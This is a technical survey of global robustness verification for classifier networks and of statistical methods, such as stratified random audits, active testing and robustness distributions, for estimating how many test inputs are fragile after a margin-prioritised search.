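Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, set the threshold on the highest softmax probability, which they call confidence. Their robustness property requires that any input with confidence above κ has the same class as every nearby input. Two inputs are nearby if each numeric feature differs by no more than a set tolerance and categorical features, such as gender, match. A fairness version instead compares inputs that differ in a sensitive attribute.

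They also join two copies of the network, and check the result with Marabou. But Marabou handles only functions made of straight pieces, and softmax is curved. They therefore approximate it in two steps. For a network with K classes and a logit margin of m, the confidence p₁ satisfies

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−m)) ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The lower limit applies when all classes other than the top one have equal probability, and the upper limit when all but the top two have negligible probability. The second step replaces the curve 1/(1 + e^(−m)) with 35 straight segments, each accurate to within 0.005. The published formula for the lower limit adds ln(K − 1) to the margin where it should subtract it, so anyone who reimplements the method should rederive that limit.

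The total error is at most

(K − 2) / (√(K − 1) + 1)² + 2e,

where e is the error of the straight segments. The first term is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.50 for ten. To certify a network at confidence κ, the tool has to prove the property at κ minus this error. For a ten-class network and κ = 0.99, that is about 0.48, below the minimum of 0.5 that the method requires.

This allowance is larger than necessary at high confidence, because the error is largest at small margins. With three classes, the two limits on p₁ differ by 0.17 at a margin of 0.35, but by only 0.02 at a margin of 4.

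The networks had at most 50 neurons. For a network that rates credit risk from the German Credit data, a binary search found a threshold of 0.75 in 45 seconds. The network has two classes, so this threshold is equivalent to a logit margin of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Networks for three other data sets were robust at thresholds just above 0.5, and two of those data sets also had only two classes. With two classes, every input has confidence above 0.5 unless the classes are exactly tied. By the step-by-step argument, a threshold that low can hold over large distances only if the numeric features rarely change the network's answer, so these proofs are weaker evidence of useful robustness than they appear.

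In a fairness test on a three-class network that predicts reoffending, the tool took almost three hours to prove that ethnicity could not change predictions with confidence above 0.999. A counterexample had a true confidence of 0.969, so the approximation left the range from 0.969 to 0.999 undecided.

### Asymmetric and symmetric guarantees

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2024 property asymmetric because only one of the two inputs has to be confident. It introduces a weaker, symmetric property, under which two inputs within ε of each other must have the same class if both have confidence above τ.

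Their example is a network with one input number x and logits (x, 0), with τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. The confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is above about 1.10 or below about −1.10. Confident inputs of different classes are therefore at least about 2.20 apart, which is more than ε, so the symmetric property holds. But the network assigns 1.1 to the first class with confidence just above 0.75 and −0.4, which is 1.5 away, to the second class with confidence 0.60, so the asymmetric property fails.

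Athavale and colleagues recommend the symmetric version for users who reject low-confidence predictions. Such a user would send the input −0.4 to a person for review, so changing 1.1 to −0.4 would not produce a wrong automatic decision. But an attacker can also change −0.4 to 1.1. The user would have rejected the original input but accepts the altered one, which has a different class. Only the asymmetric property rules out this attack, because under it a confident prediction at 1.1 guarantees the same class at −0.4.

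A user who rejects low-confidence inputs therefore needs only the symmetric version to stop an attacker from replacing one accepted answer with another, but needs the asymmetric version to trust every accepted answer under attack. Under either version, an attacker can still lower the confidence of a good input until the user rejects it.

### Tracking the difference between two runs

The 2026 tool, TwoSafe, represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes the two inputs as

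x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c.

The shared term moves both inputs together, and the separate terms let them differ by up to 0.1. TwoSafe calculates ranges for both runs and directly for the difference between them. This avoids much of the error that comes from bounding each run alone and subtracting. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, TwoSafe splits the set and tries again.

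TwoSafe replaces the condition "confidence above τ" with a logit margin of at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Every input with confidence above τ meets this condition, so the proof is valid for any number of classes. A proof at τ = 0.9 in effect covers all inputs with a logit margin of 2.20 or more. In a five-class network, these include some inputs with a confidence of only 0.69.

The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved for each network, with the running time. Each test had a two-hour limit, and 0.6 was the lowest threshold tried. LHC classifies particles at CERN, and HAR recognises human activities from wearable sensors.

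| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| LHC | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The 2024 method succeeded only on the Law School network. On the others it ran out of time or memory, or returned false counterexamples. But TwoSafe's perturbation limits are small. HAR inputs range from −1 to 1, so even the larger limit is 1/200 of the range. The usual CIFAR limit is about six times as large, as a fraction of the pixel range.

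The ACAS Xu result is also less global than the others. It covers a box in which two of the five inputs vary by only 0.05, and TwoSafe found no input in that box that reached the confidence thresholds. If none exists, the guarantee is true but covers no inputs. TwoSafe did find confident inputs for the other networks.

### Logic-gate networks

In *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoid approximation by changing the network. Each unit is a logic gate with two binary inputs, such as AND or XOR. Each class has its own group of output gates, and its score is the number of those gates that are on. Confidence is the top class's score divided by the sum of all the classes' scores.

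This confidence doesn't depend only on the margin, even with two classes. Scores of 10 and 5 give a confidence of 0.67, while scores of 100 and 90 give 0.53 despite the larger margin. A proven threshold therefore applies to the share of gates and can't be converted into a margin threshold.

Kresse and colleagues encode two copies of the network as a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, which either finds a pair of inputs that violates the property or proves that none exists. They tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five tabular data sets and used binary search to find the smallest safe threshold. In the fairness tests, where only a sensitive attribute could change, every search finished within eight hours except those for the larger German Credit networks.

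They also checked whether any valid input reached each threshold, which the 2024 study had not done. In the robustness tests on Adult, a two-class income data set, no valid input reached the threshold when each numeric feature could move by four or five steps on a scale of up to 20. On a five-class version of the same task, some networks had valid inputs that reached it.

### What a worst-case threshold says about natural inputs

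If at least one valid input lies above a threshold, the guarantee isn't vacuous, but it may still cover little of a test set. None of these studies reports the share of test inputs above its thresholds. A tester can find that share by computing the margin or confidence of every test input and counting those above the threshold.

A low share may mean that the threshold is too strict for natural inputs, not that those inputs are fragile. The fragile input that determines VHAGaR's threshold can be meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen include such inputs because meaningful images generally have no formal description.

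In a search of 70,000 dataset images, the largest margin of a fragile image at ε = 0.05 was 12 per cent of the maximum for the larger MNIST convolutional network and 26 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The thresholds over all inputs were about twice as high, at 25 and 58 per cent. Natural images with margins between these values may well be robust, but the search could have missed fragile ones, so the lower figures are not safe thresholds.

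For a fixed test set, verifying the images directly may take less work than proving a global threshold. A ten-class network has 90 pairs of original and target classes. The smaller MNIST convolutional network took 180 minutes per pair, or about 270 hours of solving time in total, though the solver can work on several pairs at once. A global threshold is more useful for a deployed system, which can check each new input against it with one forward pass.

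*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) offers a statistical alternative. It estimates the average risk of fragility over a chosen distribution of meaningful inputs, with an error bound that holds with high probability. Noise outside that distribution can't raise the estimate. However, a low average risk doesn't certify any single input, and the result may not hold if the network is used on inputs from a different distribution.

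## Estimating the robustness of a whole test set after a prioritised search

A search in order of logit margin finds counterexamples quickly because it starts with the smallest-margin inputs, which are more likely to be fragile. The failure rate among the inputs it checks therefore tends to overestimate the rate for the whole test set. The unchecked inputs can't all be counted as robust just because their margins are large, so a tester has to check some of them to estimate how many are fragile.

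### Combining a full check with a random audit

A tester can correct for the biased selection in four steps:

1. Set aside the misclassified inputs, and split the rest into a low-margin group and a high-margin group.
2. Check every input in the low-margin group.
3. Check a random sample of the high-margin group, using the same attack or verifier and the same perturbation limit.
4. Multiply the sample's failure rate by the size of the high-margin group, and add the failures from the low-margin group.

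Suppose there are 10,000 correctly classified inputs. The 1,000 with the smallest margins yield 700 counterexamples, and a random 200 of the other 9,000 yield 10, or 5 per cent. The estimated number of fragile inputs is 700 + 0.05 × 9,000 = 1,150, which is 11.5 per cent of the set. Simpler calculations give very different answers:

| Calculation | Failure rate | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 700 of the 1,000 low-margin inputs | 70% | Treats the low-margin group as typical |
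| 710 of the 1,200 inputs checked | 59% | Gives the low-margin group too much weight |
| 700 of all 10,000 inputs | 7% | Counts the high-margin group as robust |
| 1,150 of all 10,000 inputs | 11.5% | None, apart from sampling error |

The 7 per cent figure is a valid minimum, since anyone can confirm the 700 counterexamples. But about 450 of the estimated 1,150 fragile inputs, or 39 per cent, are in the group that the prioritised search never reached.

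The uncertainty comes entirely from the audit, because the tester checked the whole low-margin group. By the standard formula for stratified samples, set out in *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026), the standard error is the high-margin group's share of the set times the standard error of its failure rate:

0.9 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.0139.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of 11.5 ± 2.7 per cent, or roughly 8.8 to 14.2 per cent. With so few failures in the audit, this symmetrical interval is a little too low. Wilson's method, which works better for small counts, gives 9.5 to 15.1 per cent. If the audit had found no failures, the simple formula would give an interval of zero width, although, at 95 per cent confidence, up to about 134 of the 9,000 inputs could still be fragile.

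The tester doesn't have to fix the size of the low-margin group in advance. They can stop searching whenever counterexamples become rare, as long as they then draw the audit sample at random from all the inputs they haven't searched.

An attack may miss some fragile inputs, so the robust accuracy it implies is an upper bound, as Doldo and colleagues point out. A verifier may end some checks without an answer. If 10 of the 200 audited inputs had timed out in addition to the 10 failures, the failure rate in the high-margin group would be between 5 and 10 per cent, before sampling error. Dropping the timeouts would bias the estimate if fragile inputs time out more or less often than robust ones.

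### Finding counterexamples and measuring a rate

The prioritised search finds far more counterexamples than a random one, but it estimates the failure rate less precisely. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,200 checks across the same 10,000 inputs.

| Inputs checked | Expected counterexamples | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 low-margin inputs and a random 200 of the rest | 710 | ±2.7 points |
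| A random 1,200 of the whole set | 138 | ±1.7 points |
| A random 120 low-margin inputs and 1,080 of the rest | 138 | ±1.3 points |

A tester who only wants the rate should therefore sample both groups. Grouping by margin still helps, because each group then appears in the sample in the right proportion. Sampling 227 low-margin inputs and 973 others would give the most precise estimate, but it barely reduces the error further. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also reports little gain from optimising the split between groups, in studies where outcomes were expensive to measure. In those studies, grouping by an easily obtained prediction of the outcome reduced variance by about 20 per cent.

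The gain depends on how well the score predicts failure. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by predicted accuracy to estimate a classifier's accuracy from few labels. This made the estimate about ten times as efficient on CIFAR-10 but did not help on DMLab Frames, another image set. For robustness, the gain should be largest on networks whose margins best rank inputs by fragility.

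### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 images

Ngnawé and colleagues use the margin to extend the results of a small random sample to a whole test set. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a random subset of the test images, without regard to margin.
2. Estimate the input margin of each image in the subset with an attack, and label the image fragile or robust at the perturbation limit.
3. Find the logit-margin threshold λ that best reproduces the subset's robust accuracy, considering only thresholds that catch at least 80 per cent of its fragile images.
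4. Estimate robust accuracy as the share of the whole test set that the network classifies correctly with a margin above λ.

They drew ten subsets at each of several sizes from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. With 500 images, the estimates for the strongly margin-consistent networks were close to the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack. For most networks the average error was below 2 percentage points with 300 images, and for some the estimate was good with 100. The estimates were inaccurate for the two weakly margin-consistent CIFAR-10 networks.

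The estimate can be accurate without perfect margin consistency. Among correctly classified images, it is right whenever the number of fragile images above λ equals the number of robust images below it, because the errors cancel. In a weakly consistent network, the 80 per cent requirement may prevent the errors from cancelling. Suppose 4,000 images are fragile and 6,000 robust, all correctly classified, and a threshold that catches 80 per cent of the fragile images also flags half of the robust ones. Then 800 fragile and 3,000 robust images lie above the threshold, so the estimate is 38 per cent instead of 60.

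It is unclear how much the margin contributes to the good results. A tester could instead attack 300 random images and report the share that survive. For a network with a robust accuracy of 50 per cent, the average error would be about 2.3 points, not much more than the 2 points above. Ngnawé and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their errors also include differences between the two attacks, so the threshold may help more than it appears to here.

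The difference estimator, one of the methods that Fogliato and colleagues tested, uses predictions for the whole set and corrects them with the attack's results on a random sample. Suppose a threshold chosen on other data flags 45 per cent of all inputs as fragile. In a sample of 500, it flags 44 per cent, but the attack breaks 40 per cent. The threshold flags 4 percentage points too many in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 41 per cent. A poor threshold makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

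### Active testing

A tester can also give each input its own chance of selection instead of dividing the inputs into two groups. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed this approach in *Active Testing* (2021) to estimate a model's loss when labels are expensive. They show that a plain average over the inputs the model is least certain about overestimates the loss. They instead select inputs at random with unequal, known probabilities, and give less weight to inputs that were more likely to be selected.

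For robustness, let z be 1 if a check finds a counterexample and 0 if it does not. With M checks from a set of N inputs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/M) · Σ v_m z_m, where v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1).

Here q_m is the probability of choosing that input at step m from those still unchecked. If all unchecked inputs are equally likely, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When M is much smaller than N, the weight is close to 1/(N · q_m), so an input with four times the average chance of selection has a weight of about 1/4.

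Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) give the formula in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* and prove that the estimate is unbiased if every unchecked input has some chance of selection at each step. If some inputs have none, the estimate falls short by their total loss divided by N. In the worked example, excluding the high-margin group would miss about 450 failures and lower the estimate from 11.5 to 7 per cent. Strict sorting by margin breaks the condition that every unchecked input can be selected. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing an unchecked input uniformly at random with a small fixed probability at each step, and otherwise taking the next one in the sorted order.

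With active testing, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. However, they predicted the losses with a separate group of networks. When they instead used a ResNet-18's own entropy on Fashion-MNIST, with only 250 training images, active testing did worse than uniform sampling. In a later experiment on CIFAR-100, a network's own entropy greatly underestimated the loss on some confident mistakes.

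A fragile input with a large logit margin would cause the same problem. If its chance of selection is a tenth of the average, its weight is about 10, and finding it in a sample of 200 adds 5 percentage points to the estimate. Kossen and colleagues set a minimum selection probability to limit such jumps.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight sampling methods for finding misclassified images and estimating accuracy at the same time. With 200 labels on MNIST, simple random sampling found 14.6 mistakes on average. Sampling in proportion to one minus the model's confidence found 69.8, and its estimate was similarly accurate. Another method, which combined groups with unequal sampling probabilities, gave estimates with large errors whenever it found a mistake the model had made with high confidence. The same researchers had introduced DeepEST, which follows clusters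 of likely mistakes, in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021). It found even more mistakes on MNIST but gave less accurate estimates.

Intervals are also harder to calculate for active testing than for a fixed audit. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used active testing to reduce estimation error, typically by 25 to 50 per cent compared with random sampling. They estimated the remaining error from a single run by resampling its weighted losses, but their approximate 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 88 per cent of the time. For a tester who has already finished a sorted search, the random audit is simpler and its error is well understood.

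### Robustness distributions

A failure rate describes robustness at a single perturbation limit. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measure the critical ε of each correctly classified input, which is the largest limit at which a verifier can prove that the class stays correct. The critical ε is a lower bound on the input margin, whereas a minimum-perturbation attack gives an upper bound. The critical ε values of many inputs form a robustness distribution.

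Suppose two networks have these critical ε values on five inputs:

| Network | Critical ε values | Robust at 0.005 | Robust at 0.01 | Robust at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002, 0.011, 0.012, 0.012, 0.013 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| B | 0.009, 0.030, 0.040, 0.050, 0.060 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

At a limit of 0.01 the networks look the same, but the distributions show that A has one very fragile input and that its other inputs only just pass, while most of B's inputs pass easily. Jung and Szyller likewise recommend reporting severity (how small a change causes a failure) separately from how many inputs fail.

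To find each critical ε, Bosman and colleagues used a form of binary search over 200 limits between 0.001 and 0.399. They ran several queries in parallel and cancelled any that another result made unnecessary. If the last proof was at 0.021 and the next counterexample was at 0.035, with only timeouts between them, they recorded 0.021, so the resulting distribution is cautious.

They applied this to 12 ordinary MNIST networks, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each. For 11 networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the critical ε follows a bell curve. Using this curve to predict the number of very fragile inputs would be risky, because a statistical test on 100 images can easily miss a poor fit at the extremes. For most of the adversarially trained networks they studied, the values did not fit the curve.

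Computing a robustness distribution takes much more processor time than computing a single rate. With two parallel queries, each MNIST image took about 12 queries and 3.5 hours of processor time on average. At that speed, the 1,200 checks in the worked example would take 4,250 processor-hours. A minimum-perturbation attack is a faster substitute.

A distribution built only from low-margin inputs is as biased as a failure rate built from them, and the same weights correct both. In the example, the share of the test set that is fragile at any given limit is 0.1 times the share in the low-margin group plus 0.9 times the share in the audit sample.

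### What to report

A report of a prioritised search should give readers enough information to recalculate the estimate:

- the score used to sort the inputs, including whether it starts from the predicted or the true class
- the threshold between the groups, and the number of inputs on each side
- the share of each group checked, and how the tester chose the audit sample
- the attack or verifier, its settings and time limit, and the norm and perturbation limit
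- the counterexamples, proofs and undecided checks in each group, with failed attacks listed separately from proofs
- the weighted estimate and its interval, and the number of misclassified inputs left out

For the worked example, a short version might read: "We sorted 10,000 correctly classified images by logit margin. We ran AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞ on the 1,000 images with margins below 1.5 and on a random 200 of the other 9,000. It found adversarial examples for 700 of the first group and 10 of the second. We estimate that it would find them for 11.5 per cent of all 10,000 images (95 per cent interval 8.8 to 14.2)."
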